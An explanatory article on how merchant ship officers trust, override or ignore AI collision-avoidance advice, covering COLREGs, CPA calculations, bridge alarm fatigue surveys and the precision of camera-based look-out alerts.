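# How bridge officers trust, override or ignore AI navigation recommendations

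## What the systems tell the officer of the watch and how an officer can respond

AI navigation aids for crewed merchant ships monitor the traffic around a ship and advise the officer on the bridge. Some only draw attention to another vessel, while others also propose a change of course or speed. The officer decides what the ship does and may follow the advice, reject it or ignore it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, distinguishes four degrees of ship autonomy. These ships belong to the lowest degree, which *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes as covering ships with automated processes and decision support. The higher degrees cover remote control and full autonomy.

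### The watch and its instruments

The deck officers of a merchant ship take turns in charge of navigation. The one on duty is the officer of the watch, who works under the authority of the master, the ship's captain. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reproduces the international watchkeeping code as it then stood, which makes the officer the master's representative, with primary responsibility for navigating safely and obeying the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The COLREGs apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate, according to IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*.

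Rule 5 in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". An AI system on the bridge is arguably one of those means. If so, an officer should not disregard it without a reason, but also cannot use it in place of sight and hearing.

The watchkeeping code also says that a crew member posted as look-out may not do other work that would interfere with the look-out. In daylight the officer may be the only look-out, but only if weather, visibility and traffic make this safe and help can reach the bridge at once. The officer must call the master if in any doubt or if the movements of other ships cause concern, but must act without waiting if the ship needs immediate action. The code also requires the officer to know the equipment's operating limitations,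 which is demanding when the equipment is an AI system whose failures follow no pattern the crew can see.

Officers get most of their information about traffic from three older instruments, which Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*. ARPA is radar that tracks other vessels and calculates how close they will come. Its "trial manoeuvre" function lets the officer test a change of course or speed on the screen before making it. AIS is a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. ECDIS is the electronic chart display, which shows the planned route and can warn of shallow water ahead. All three have gaps. For example, radar can miss a small boat or a weak echo, and AIS shows only vessels that transmit.

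AI systems add two kinds of output, target alerts and suggested manoeuvres. A target is any vessel or object that the bridge equipment detects or tracks, and a target alert is a notice that one needs attention. The alert may come from a camera that has detected a boat, as in Orca AI's system, or from a calculation that a tracked ship will pass too close. A suggested manoeuvre is a proposed change of course or speed, like those produced by Wärtsilä's manoeuvring adviser. An officer can often check an alert by looking out of the window. A suggestion takes longer to check because it also involves judging who should give way, how much sea room there is and what the other ship will do next.

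### One encounter in numbers

Suppose the officer's ship is steering north at 15 knots on a clear day in open water. Another ship, the target, is 4 miles to the north and 4 miles to the east, steering west at 14 knots. (A mile at sea is 1,852 metres, and a knot is one such mile per hour.) The officer needs to know how close the two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed (the closest point of approach, or CPA) and how long it will take to reach that point (the time to CPA, or TCPA).

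Both figures come from the target's motion relative to own ship. Let X and Y be the target's distance east and north of own ship. Let Vx and Vy be the target's eastward and northward speed minus own ship's. Then:

TCPA = −(X·Vx + Y·Vy) / (Vx² + Vy²)

CPA = |X·Vy − Y·Vx| / √(Vx² + Vy²)

Here X and Y are both 4. Vx is −14 because the target moves west at 14 knots and own ship has no east-west motion. Vy is −15 because own ship moves north at 15 knots and the target has no north-south motion. The TCPA is therefore 116/421 of an hour, or about 16.5 minutes. The CPA is 4/20.5, or about 0.2 miles. This is about 360 metres, less than the length of the largest container ships, and the formula treats each ship as a single point.

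An officer could reach the same conclusion with only a compass. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. The target bears 045° at the start, 046° after six minutes and 048° after ten.

The predicted narrow miss of 0.2 miles should not reassure anyone, because the CPA is zero if the target is really making 15 knots and not 14. The calculation also depends on both ships holding their course and speed. Yan, Sang and colleagues, in *CPA calculation method based on AIS position prediction*, point out that the usual method neglects changes of speed and the rate of turn, so its result no longer supports the officer's decision once the other ship begins to manoeuvre. They propose using the turn and speed data in AIS messages to predict a curved track, which helps with a turn already under way but cannot reveal one that the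 other officer is still considering.

Own ship has to give way. The two vessels are in sight of one another on crossing courses, and neither is overtaking, because neither is coming up from behind the other's beam. Under Rule 15, the power-driven ship that has the other on her starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Rule 16 requires early and substantial action. The target is the "stand-on" vessel and must at first keep her course and speed. If fog kept the ships from seeing each other, these roles would not apply, and Rule 19 would require both to take avoiding action in ample time.

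The obvious manoeuvre is a turn to starboard, which takes own ship behind the target. The table gives the CPA for that turn and for several alternatives. The figures are calculated for a ship that turns instantly and loses no speed, so every option looks slightly better than it would be in practice.

| Own ship's action | CPA | Ship that passes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0.2 miles | Own ship |
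| Turns 30° to starboard at once | 1.4 miles | Target |
| Turns 30° to starboard after 4.5 minutes | 0.9 miles | Target |
| Turns 30° to starboard after 8 minutes | 0.6 miles | Target |
| Turns 30° to starboard after 12 minutes | 0.2 miles | Target |
| Turns 60° to starboard at once | 2.8 miles | Target |
| Turns 30° to port at once | 1.8 miles | Own ship |

Each minute of delay costs a little under a tenth of a mile. After twelve minutes the 30° turn gains almost nothing.

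The alert settings, as well as the officer, can delay a turn. ARPA and similar systems usually raise an alert when the CPA and the TCPA both fall below chosen limits. In their Swedish simulator trials, Aylward and colleagues set the CPA limit at 0.5 miles and the TCPA limit at 20 to 24 minutes, and this target would trigger an alert immediately at those settings. With a TCPA limit of 12 minutes, the alert would come 4.5 minutes later, and an officer who waited for it and then turned without hesitation would pass at 0.9 miles instead of 1.4.

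### Compliance, override and ignoring

Now suppose that a system on the bridge raises an alert for the target and suggests a turn of 30° to starboard.

In checked compliance, the officer checks the advice and then acts on it. The officer might find the target by eye, take two bearings, look for other vessels on the starboard side and run the turn as a trial manoeuvre on the ARPA. This is the right response in this encounter, because the officer has a quarter of an hour available and a check of a minute or two reduces the passing distance by less than 0.2 miles.

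Unchecked compliance means turning simply because the system displayed the suggestion. The ship still passes at 1.4 miles, so the track alone does not show whether the officer checked. The outcomes differ when the suggestion is wrong. Acting without a check can still be defensible if time is very short, for instance when an alert reports a small boat close ahead and the sea on one side is known to be clear. Rule 7 of the COLREGs supports arguments both for and against acting on an alert that the officer cannot confirm. It provides that "if there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist", which favours acting. But it also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, and an alert is fairly scanty information if the officer does not know its basis.

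An officer overrides a recommendation by considering it and deliberately doing something else. Suppose a fishing boat with its nets out is almost stopped two miles away on a bearing of 030°. It does not transmit on AIS, and the system has no other source of data. The suggested 30° turn would point own ship straight at it. Rule 8 allows a ship to avoid a close-quarters situation by changing course alone only if the turn does not create another one, and Rule 18 requires a power-driven vessel to keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing. An officer who has seen the boat can turn 60° instead, passing about a mile from it and 2.8 miles from the original target. This override is justified because the officer has information that the system lacks.

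A system can also have all the relevant data and still give poor advice. If it ranked manoeuvres by CPA alone, it would put 30° to port, with a CPA of 1.8 miles, above 30° to starboard, with 1.4. But the port turn takes own ship across the target's bow, which the give-way vessel should avoid under Rule 15. The turn could also be dangerous if the other officer lost patience and acted. Under Rule 17, a stand-on vessel that decides to act should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a ship on her own port side. The target would probably turn to starboard, and both ships would then be heading north-west into the same area. An officer is therefore right to reject the port turn, even though its predicted CPA is larger.

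Overrides can be bad too. An officer who is behind schedule might consider the suggested starboard turn, see a CPA of 0.2 miles on the present course and decide that own ship will get across in time. This officer has overridden the advice rather than ignored it, but has still breached the duty to give way.

Ignoring advice means silencing it or passing over it without assessing it. In this encounter, the officer silences the alarm and returns to another task. The other ship, as the stand-on vessel, may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that own ship is not doing so, and must manoeuvre once action by own ship alone can no longer prevent the collision. As soon as the other ship turns, the CPA on own ship's screen no longer predicts how close the ships will pass.

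An officer can reasonably pass over an alert only briefly, while dealing with a more urgent danger. An officer who is already turning away from a boat two minutes ahead should not stop to study a ship sixteen minutes away, but should come back to it. Silencing an alarm can also look like ignoring it when the officer has already assessed the target. The officer may have seen the target ten minutes ago, taken its bearing and decided when to turn, so the alarm adds nothing. A recording of button presses would not distinguish this officer from one who silenced the alarm carelessly.

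### Trust, over-reliance and alarm fatigue

Research on automation treats trust as a belief. On a ship's bridge, it is the officer's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Compliance is the act of following an alert or suggestion, with or without checking it. Trust and compliance often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, an officer may distrust a system and still follow its recommendation to turn to starboard because the turn is plainly correct.

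An officer's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. For example, a camera system might rarely err in daylight on the open sea but often mistake wave crests for boats in rough weather. An officer with calibrated trust reacts quickly to its alerts in the first setting and double-checks them in the second. To do this, the officer needs some way to learn where the system fails, whether from training, experience or the display.

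Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its reliability warrants. An officer may follow a wrong suggestion without checking it, or treat the absence of an alert as proof that the sea is clear. The second form involves no advice at all, as when an officer does not look for a fishing boat because the screen shows nothing. The navigators whom Aylward and colleagues interviewed raised this worry and noted that the same danger already exists with radar and ECDIS.

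Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many that needed no action. These needless alerts are of two kinds, which have different remedies. A false alert reports an object that isn't there or misjudges a real one. For example, the system may label a wave crest as a boat, or get a ship's speed wrong so that a safe crossing looks dangerous. A nuisance alert is correct but needs no action. If the officer in the worked encounter has set a CPA limit of 2 miles, the alarm may keep sounding after the 30° turn to starboard because the CPA of 1.4 miles is still below the limit. The system is working as set up, but the officer has already dealt with the target.

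Better sensors and software can reduce false alerts, but reducing nuisance alerts requires different limits. Tighter limits interrupt the officer less often but leave less room to manoeuvre when a warning comes. In the same encounter, the delayed alert left half a mile less.

Alarm fatigue is easy to mistake for low trust. An officer who gets sixty accurate alerts in a watch, only two of which require a manoeuvre, may consider the system accurate and still respond more slowly to the sixtieth alert than to the first. Some discounting is sensible, since most of the alerts need no action, but the danger is that the officer also responds slowly to the two that do. Calibrated distrust is more selective, because the officer discounts alerts in conditions where they are unreliable and responds promptly elsewhere.

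### What officers say and what they do

Questionnaires are the usual way to measure trust. An officer rates statements about a system, or about automation in general, on a scale that typically runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The answers are useful evidence about officers' attitudes and whether they will welcome a product, but they do not measure behaviour. The questions are general and answered at leisure, whereas on the bridge the officer receives advice in the middle of other work and must decide about one target at one moment. Behaviour also has causes besides trust, such as a company instruction to follow the system or the presence of the master. An officer who reports high trust might still check every suggestion out of habit, and a sceptical officer might accept every suggestion at the end of a long night.

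Researchers have responded by combining methods. Zhang and colleagues' review, which deals mainly with people who supervise ships from shore, lists trust questionnaires, behavioural and performance indicators, and measurements of brain activity. Aylward's 2022 thesis, *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support*, drew on questionnaires, interviews, observation and records of ship manoeuvres, with 65 bridge officers and 16 operators of shore-based traffic services taking part. It reports gaps between work as others intend it and work as users actually do it, which is a reason for caution about predictions based on what people expect to do.

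A simulator shows the decisions officers actually make, and the researcher can give every participant the same encounter. But participants know they are being watched, and their mistakes put no one in danger. Sessions also last minutes or hours, while alarm fatigue may take weeks of needless alerts to develop. Records from ships at sea avoid these problems. They can show that an alert sounded at 14:02 and that the ship turned at 14:05, but they don't show why it turned unless someone asked the officer or recorded the bridge.

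The same uncertainty affects any count of how often officers agree with advice. In the worked encounter, a competent officer would turn to starboard even with no AI system on board, so making that turn when the system suggests it does not show that the advice influenced the officer. Several navigators in the Swedish trials described the adviser as confirming a decision they had already made. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 in 100 officers turn to starboard without advice and 85 in 100 do so with it. A report could truthfully state that 85% acted in line with the system, although the advice raised the share by only five percentage points.

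Researchers can better estimate the effect of the advice by recording the officer's plan before showing the suggestion, or by comparing similar officers with and without the system. They can also deliberately show a wrong suggestion, such as a turn to port across the target's bow. An officer who then makes that turn has almost certainly followed the advice.

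## Alarm fatigue in the 2019 and 2026 surveys of bridge alerts

An AI system's target alerts reach an officer who already hears alerts from the radar, the chart display, the radio and the engine controls. Two surveys of people who work on ships' bridges covered those older alerts. The Shipowners' Club, a marine insurer, published one in July 2019, and the International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA) published the other in March 2026. Neither covered AI, but officers probably bring the habits they learned from older alarms to new ones.

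### The alert load

Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, compared recent bridge alarm data with figures from nearly two decades earlier. Alarms per hour had risen by 197% in open sea, 70% in coastal waters and 6% in confined waters, according to the press release in Nafsgreen's *Alarms on ships must be rationalised to support crew welfare*. Researchers recorded bridge alarms on two cruise ships of the same design, so the trend on cargo ships may be different.

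The rise is steepest on the watches where an AI look-out might help most. Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026), which draws on interviews with suppliers of such systems, says an electronic look-out is most useful in good weather on the open sea, when little is changing and a tired or bored officer may miss something.

### What pilots reported in 2026

A maritime pilot is a local expert who boards a ship to direct its navigation in difficult waters, usually near a port. Pilots are not crew members, and the officer of the watch stays on the bridge with them. Pilots see the bridges of many ships, but only during the part of the voyage when alerts are most frequent.

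IMPA's *Results of a Survey on Bridge Alert Management* (2026) reports 632 responses, equal to 10% of the pilots the association represents. Of the respondents, 99% worked in areas where ships must take a pilot. Tankers and gas carriers accounted for 36% of the responses, bulk carriers for 29% and container ships for 24%. IMPA distributed the survey through its own membership, and pilots who find alarms irritating were probably more willing to respond.

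Most questions asked each pilot to estimate a share of alerts. The table shows what percentage of pilots chose each answer.

| Share of alerts that, in the pilot's estimate, were: | All | Over 70% | 40–70% | 20–40% | Under 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats for the same situation | 14% | 57% | 14% | 4% | 10% |
| Silenced without action required | 27% | 45% | 7% | 7% | 14% |
| Due to company navigation policies | 21% | 55% | 18% | 6% | 1% |
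| Due to operational conditions | 17% | 45% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| Distracting the bridge team from monitoring safety | 33% | 45% | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| In need of action other than silencing | 11% | 14% | 8% | 5% | 62% |
| Necessary for a ship under pilotage | 3% | 5% | 3% | 9% | 80% |

The second row shows the survey's best-known result, that 72% of pilots estimated that more than 70% of alerts were silenced without action. The 72% is a share of pilots, not of alerts. The average estimate of the share of alerts silenced would be about 63% if every pilot's estimate lay at the bottom of the chosen band, and about 83% if every estimate lay at the top. These averages reflect pilots' impressions, since nobody counted alerts.

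IMPA's summary refers to alerts "silenced without action", which could describe careless officers, but the label on its chart is "silenced without action required", which describes needless alerts. Neither the survey nor a record of button presses can show whether officers had already assessed an alert or silenced it without looking.

A quarter of the pilots, however, thought that more than 70% of alerts did need action other than silencing. IMPA's summary omits this finding. According to the summary, 89% of pilots considered more than 70% of alerts unnecessary. But the chart for that question shows only verbal answers, such as "most are unnecessary", so the 70% threshold may be IMPA's interpretation of these answers.

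67% of pilots said alerts came mainly from either navigation equipment, including ECDIS, or the group comprising radar, ARPA and AIS. IMPA concludes that navigation equipment produces the majority of alerts. The answers make that plausible, but the 67% is a share of pilots rather than of alerts.

Pilots cited company policy even more often, with 76% attributing more than 70% of alerts to it. 62% attributed more than 70% to operational conditions, and since those figures add up to 138%, at least 38% of pilots must have given both answers. The two causes can easily overlap. For example, a company might set a depth or distance limit that suits the open sea but triggers repeated alerts in a narrow channel. A visiting pilot may not always know who chose the limit, though.

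IMPA also asked how well alerts served the aims of regulation V/15 of SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea. The regulation requires bridge equipment to help the crew and pilot work safely and effectively. Alerts were rated worst for the pilot's situational awareness and for directing navigation safely, with 87% of respondents calling them ineffective or very ineffective for each. The figure was 86% for the pilot's decision-making and 79% for the bridge team's. It was lowest, at 60%, for knowing whether the equipment was working. Some pilots commented that a member of the bridge team was assigned to silence alerts during pilotage.

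IMPA gathered these answers to support proposals for new rules, so it had an interest in the result. Its figures are good evidence that many pilots consider bridge alerts a nuisance, but much weaker evidence of how officers behave on a long watch without a pilot.

### The 2019 survey of ships' officers

For the earlier survey, the Shipowners' Club questioned bridge officers directly in 2017 and 2018, working with psychologists at Royal Holloway, University of London. It circulated the questionnaire through industry bodies, including InterManager, the trade association for ship managers. The Club's *Investigating the effects of bridge alarms* doesn't state the sample size, but it gives 56 people as 24% of participants, which implies a total of about 230. Most participants were masters.

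False alarms were a problem for 89% of participants, and 66% considered alarms hard to detect. Although 85% were aware of the alarms and the systems behind them, 57% disagreed that alarms were graded by sound. In written comments, many complained that every alarm had the same tone. An officer may therefore know what each alarm means but still have to walk to the panel to find out which one is sounding.

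Forty-five percent of respondents agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating because the alarms sound repeatedly for no apparent reason. Agreement was 44% among masters and 60% among third officers, who are usually the most junior on the watch. Probably few third officers answered, given how many masters did, and masters may have been describing their crews' habits as well as their own.

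The 77% figure from this survey comes from responses to a statement that frequently recurring alarms are sometimes ignored, or silenced without being acted on, because other watchkeeping duties take priority. The Club suggested that the result "could be taken as indicating" that 77% of crew do not want to be disturbed. In Marine Log's *Frequent bridge warnings are causing "alarm fatigue"*, InterManager's secretary general, Kuba Szymanski, said that 77% want alarms to be useful and not a nuisance. Both paraphrases make the result sound less worrying than it is, because the original statement was about neglected alarms.

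The 24% figure is the share of participants who never or seldom engaged the bridge navigational watch alarm, a device that checks that the officer is awake and alert. Maritime Professional's *Survey* (2019) attributes this to frequent false alarms, but the Club's account gives no reason.

The two surveys do not show whether alarm fatigue improved or worsened between 2019 and 2026. They covered different groups, and the Club asked about false alarms whereas IMPA asked mainly about unnecessary ones. An accurate depth alert that repeats every few minutes would count as unnecessary in IMPA's survey but perhaps not as false in the Club's.

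### From repeated alerts to silencing first

Suppose a ship is following a buoyed channel into port, and the chart display raises an alert for shallow water beside the channel. The officer looks up, sees the buoys in the right places and silences the alert. A few minutes later it sounds again for the same shallow water. After several of these alerts, the officer has learned that they almost never require action.

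Each check takes the officer's attention away from the traffic and the pilot's orders, while silencing the alarm takes a second and brings immediate quiet. The officer therefore starts to silence alarms before checking them. This can be sensible, since it is hard to talk or think over an alarm, and it does no harm if the check follows. But the sound was also the reminder to check, so if another alert or a question from the pilot comes first, the officer may never do it.

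Lloyd's Register observed something similar during a cruise ship's departure, described in *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025). Of the 42 alarms the observer noted, the watchkeeper silenced 34 as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The system recorded 106 alarms. Lloyd's Register attributes the 64 that the observer did not note partly to alarms that sounded at the same time, and partly to alarms that the watchkeeper had silenced but never acknowledged. These stayed inactive and did not sound again, so the watchkeeper could miss a recurrence. The article covers a single departure and does not specify whether the watchkeeper was on the bridge or in the engine control room.

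The best evidence on how crews adapt comes from DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, a joint study by the Danish and British marine accident investigators. The investigators interviewed 155 ECDIS users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters in 2018, according to MAIB's announcement, *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*. Some users routinely accepted alerts without investigating them. Others left the alarm limits unset or muted the alarms, and some physically disabled the sounder when the software did not allow muting.

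These workarounds are easiest to understand in a channel, with a pilot aboard and everyone watching the water. But the accident reports the investigators reviewed also described workarounds in coastal and open waters, where alerts are rarer and a lone officer may need them more. The investigators found this difficult to understand. Officers may keep the habit after the conditions that produced it have passed, or may simply not reconnect a sounder after leaving port.

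The *CSL Thames* ran aground in the Sound of Mull, Scotland, in 2011 with the audible alarm on its ECDIS disabled. The officer of the watch had turned towards shallow water to avoid another vessel and was not monitoring the ECDIS, whose depth setting did not suit the ship's draught. The study's summary of the case does not establish that alarm fatigue was why the alarm was disabled.

None of these studies followed the same officers as needless alerts accumulated. The sequence described above is an inference that fits the interviews and observations, but no researcher has measured it on a bridge.

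### How the international standard ranks alerts

The IMO tried to standardize bridge alerts in 2010 with *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management*. The British government's guidance on applying it, *Bridge alert management*, lists three alert priorities for navigation equipment: alarms, warnings and cautions. An alarm requires immediate attention and action. A warning requires immediate attention but no immediate action, because the situation is not yet hazardous, though it could become so. A caution, the lowest priority, alerts the officer to an unusual but non-urgent condition.

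The standard also sorts alerts by where the officer can assess them. To assess a category A alert, the officer needs the graphics on the equipment that raised it, such as the radar picture. The officer can assess a category B alert from the information on a central alert panel alone. Category C covers alerts that officers must know about but cannot acknowledge from the bridge, such as some engine faults.

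Ranking should help an officer who faces several alerts at once to choose the right one. It helps less with repeated alerts, because the rank reflects the kind of condition and not whether the officer has already dealt with it. A correctly ranked alarm can therefore still be a nuisance alert. Lloyd's Register recorded bridge alarms on two cruise ships that both complied with the standard, so compliance alone did not keep the number of alarms low.

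Regulators have begun to reconsider the current approach to bridge alerts. IMPA (2026) reports that the IMO sub-committee drafting a standard for engine control rooms rejected the current bridge system as its model. *Bridge Alarm Overload*, published by the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), reports that another sub-committee was expected to start discussing the pilots' findings on 22 June 2026, with a formal IMPA proposal to follow at IMO's Maritime Safety Committee.

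### Reluctance to use warning functions

An officer who has switched off an alert function, or never set it up, receives no alert to silence. Andrew Moll, the chief inspector of the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), raised this problem in its *Annual Report 2024*, published in July 2025. After listing several recent collisions between merchant ships, he wrote that humans make poor monitors and can be "reluctant to utilise system functions that will alert them to impending problems".

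Moll based the remark on the ECDIS study, not on separate evidence from those collisions, and said MAIB would look into the matter in future investigations. "Reluctant" may also be a little unfair to the officers. Many of the ECDIS users did not understand the settings well, some feared they could not restore them after a change, and company procedures discouraged others from adjusting anything. An officer who leaves a guard zone unset for one of these reasons may have no objection to being warned.

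### Whether the findings carry over to AI alerts

The strongest reason to expect the same behaviour with AI is that officers hear all the alerts together. Suppose the older equipment produces 20 alerts an hour, of which two need action, and a new AI system adds four, of which two need action. If the AI alerts have a distinctive sound, the officer can learn that half of them need action. If they sound like the others, the officer hears 24 alerts an hour, of which one in six needs action, and has no reason to respond faster to the AI alerts. The complaints about identical tones in the 2019 survey suggest this is a realistic risk.

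Other differences make the surveys a poor guide to how often officers would silence AI alerts. Many of the pilots' complaints were about repeated alerts for situations the bridge team already knew about. A camera system may report a small boat that nobody has seen, and may show a picture that the officer can check in a second or two. An officer could reasonably silence a fifth depth alert in a channel and still look immediately for a newly reported boat. Software could even reduce the number of alerts by grouping repeats or holding back alerts for targets already dealt with, though neither survey offers evidence that any product does this.

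Neither survey measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct. To find out whether alarm fatigue carries over to AI alerts, researchers would need logs from the same ships before and after an AI system was installed, including officers' response times to its alerts and to the older ones. They would also need to know which alerts required action.

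## False alerts and crew use of the Orca AI camera system

Orca AI sells a camera-based look-out that alerts the officer of the watch to vessels and other objects around the ship. Its co-founder, Dor Raviv, says in Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* that more than 1,200 ships use it. Lloyd's Register assessed the system on one of these ships during a voyage in the Mediterranean, and Orca AI and the marine insurer NorthStandard analysed a year of data from 139 ships. Published accounts of the two projects do not include how often officers acted on an alert.

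### From camera image to target alert

The cameras sit in a fixed unit, the SeaPod, on top of the bridge. Day cameras record visible light, while thermal cameras record heat and can pick out a boat in the dark if it is warmer or colder than its surroundings. Together they cover up to 360 degrees. Software finds objects in the images, classifies them, estimates their distance and displays the results on the bridge console. According to Computer Weekly, Orca AI designed the system to find close-range targets and those that older equipment may not show. The fishing boat without AIS in the earlier encounter is one example.

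Besides mistaking wave crests for boats, the software may miss a grey hull against a grey sea. It may also classify a boat that is fishing as an ordinary motor boat, which can change who has to give way.

Distance is harder for a camera than for radar, which times an echo. One method uses the camera's height above the water and the angle at which it looks down at the object's waterline:

distance = camera height / tan(angle below the horizontal)

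A camera's height and a boat's angle below the horizontal can be used to estimate the boat's distance, but small errors in the angle matter more at long range. For a camera 30 metres above a flat sea, a boat one mile away is 0.93° below the horizontal and a boat four miles away is 0.23° below it. If the measured angle is 0.05° too small, the nearer boat appears to be 1.06 miles away and the farther one 5.1 miles away. Orca AI may use another method, or combine the images with radar and AIS. With any method, a poor distance estimate makes the speed and CPA calculated from it less accurate, which can cause a false alert.

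### The Lloyd's Register voyage

Lloyd's Register assessed the Orca AI system on a feeder container ship, which carries containers between a large hub port and smaller ones. The ship sailed 828 miles from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta by way of Bar in Montenegro. The route included open sea, the Strait of Messina, the anchorage at Marsaxlokk and busy water near the ports. Han Beng Koe, a ship performance specialist at Lloyd's Register, was aboard and gave feedback on the system's performance and usability during the voyage.

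The assessment used crew feedback and two measures of accuracy: precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real targets that the system reports). Computer Weekly does not report the crew's feedback or the results for either measure. Koe said the voyage gave "a clear indication of the performance potential" of such technology, which is encouraging but can't be compared with other results.

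Lloyd's Register checked the system against "established navigation references", which the article does not identify. They probably included radar and AIS. If they included nothing else, they would be a poor test of the system's main selling point. If the camera found a small wooden boat that did not appear on radar or transmit on AIS, an assessor relying on those two instruments would count the correct alert as false. If the camera missed the boat too, the assessor would not record a miss, and the measured recall would be too high. An assessor with binoculars can correct some of these errors, but one person cannot watch the whole horizon for the whole voyage.

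One voyage is also a small sample. At 15 knots, an 828-mile voyage takes about 55 hours, or roughly 14 four-hour watches. If three targets in each watch needed attention, there would be 42 in total. A system that found 40 of them would have a measured recall of 95%, but with so few targets, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 99%.

Second-hand evidence of crews' opinions comes from a poll at a webinar that the maritime publisher Riviera held in association with Orca AI in May 2025. Attendees reported what feedback seafarers had given them about AI tools on board. Of those who voted, 17% chose "mostly positive", 35% "mixed" and 3% "mostly negative", while the remaining 45% had received little feedback or had no such tools. Almost two-thirds of those with feedback to report therefore described it as mixed. The question covered AI tools of every kind, so the results are weak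 evidence about Orca AI's alerts. The negative option also mentioned only surveillance, control and job security, so attendees had no obvious way to report complaints about false alerts.

### How an accurate system can produce mostly needless alerts

This example is invented, and its figures do not describe Orca AI's system. During a watch, 60 targets come within range, and three need the officer's attention. The system flags 95% of the targets that need attention and 10% of the other 57. The table shows the average results over many such watches at this 10% rate and at a rate of 2%.

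| Average per watch | Flags 10% of other targets | Flags 2% of other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for targets that need attention | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Alerts for other targets | 5.70 | 1.14 |
| All alerts | 8.55 | 3.99 |
| Precision | 33% | 71% |
| Targets needing attention that the system misses | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Targets that don't need attention outnumber those that do by 19 to 1, so when the system wrongly flags 10% of them, only one alert in three matters, even though it catches nearly every important target. Cutting the false rate to 2% raises precision to about seven in ten and leaves recall unchanged.

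The same problem arises in hospitals, where software warns staff that a patient may be about to deteriorate. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula, which in the terms used here is:

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + f × (1 − p))

p is the share of all targets that need attention, and f is the share of the other targets that the system flags. In their hospital example, p is 2% and recall is 99%, so raising f from 1% to 4% cuts precision from about 66% to 33%.

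Precision therefore depends on where the ship sails as well as on the system. If one target in 100 needed attention, the system with the 10% false rate would have a precision of about 9%, meaning that about one alert in eleven would be useful. A shipowner could not use a precision figure from the Strait of Messina to predict precision on an ocean crossing.

Precision also depends on what counts as a correct alert. In the invented example, an alert is correct if the target needs attention. An assessor testing a camera might instead count it as correct if there is a boat where the system shows one. A system could score 97% on that test while most of the boats it reported were harmless. The officer would then receive few false alerts but many nuisance alerts. The example also leaves out alerts for wave crests and other objects that are not targets. Three alerts per watch for wave crests would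 reduce the first system's precision from one in three to one in four.

Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide when few targets matter. The first system classifies 90% of the 60 targets correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would classify 57 of them correctly, or 95%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that automation less than about 70–75% reliable may leave people worse off than no automation. This rule is of limited use if reliability means overall accuracy, as it does in the paper's experiments, because both invented systems and the one that never raises an alert are well above that threshold.

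Designers often set alarm thresholds very low, accepting many false alerts because missing a real danger is worse. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach. Most of the resulting alarms are false, so people trust the system less and respond more slowly or less often. This approach can therefore make officers less likely to respond when an alert signals a real danger.

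### The case for checking each alert

An alert from the less precise system is still useful. Before any alert, a target has a one in 20 chance of needing attention. That chance rises to one in three if the system flags the target and falls to about one in 340 if it does not. The officer should therefore look at flagged targets first, even though most of them will not need attention.

Checking every alert also takes little time. At 30 seconds each, the first system's alerts would take a little over four minutes of a four-hour watch. An officer who checked only every second alert would save about two minutes, but the alerts would then lead them to check fewer than half of the important targets. An officer who turned for every alert without checking would make between five and six needless manoeuvres per watch, some of which could create new dangers. Romero-Brufau and colleagues similarly consider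 a precision below 50% acceptable in hospitals if the danger is severe and the check is brief.

With the more precise system, checking alerts takes about two minutes per watch and usually reveals something important. This gives the officer more reason to check promptly, but also makes it more tempting to act without checking. About three in ten alerts still concern targets that need no attention, so an officer who turned for every alert would make about one needless manoeuvre per watch. Checking is therefore still worthwhile unless there is too little time for it.

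This arithmetic holds only if officers check the ninth alert as carefully as the first. Alarm fatigue is one reason to doubt that they do, and experiments with car drivers suggest that even fairly precise warnings can lose their effect. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos, with beeps to warn of hazards. The first experiment had 46 drivers, and every video contained a hazard. There were no false alarms, but the system missed a fifth of the hazards. Drivers located hazards faster with a beep, by about 0.4 seconds when it came early.

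The second experiment, with 48 other drivers, added videos without hazards and beeps that were false alarms. For one group, 80 of the 100 beeps accompanied a real hazard, a precision of 80%. That is higher than the precision of either invented system, yet the beeps did not help drivers detect hazards faster or more accurately. The group whose beeps had a precision of 50% did no better.

An officer might react quite differently to a camera alert than the drivers did to the beeps. The drivers were watching closely for a few seconds at a time and found most hazards unaided, so the beeps could add little. An officer several hours into a quiet watch may benefit more from an alert. A camera system can also show the officer where to look, which the beeps did not. Still, the experiment shows that people may not use warnings even when 70% or 80% of them are correct.

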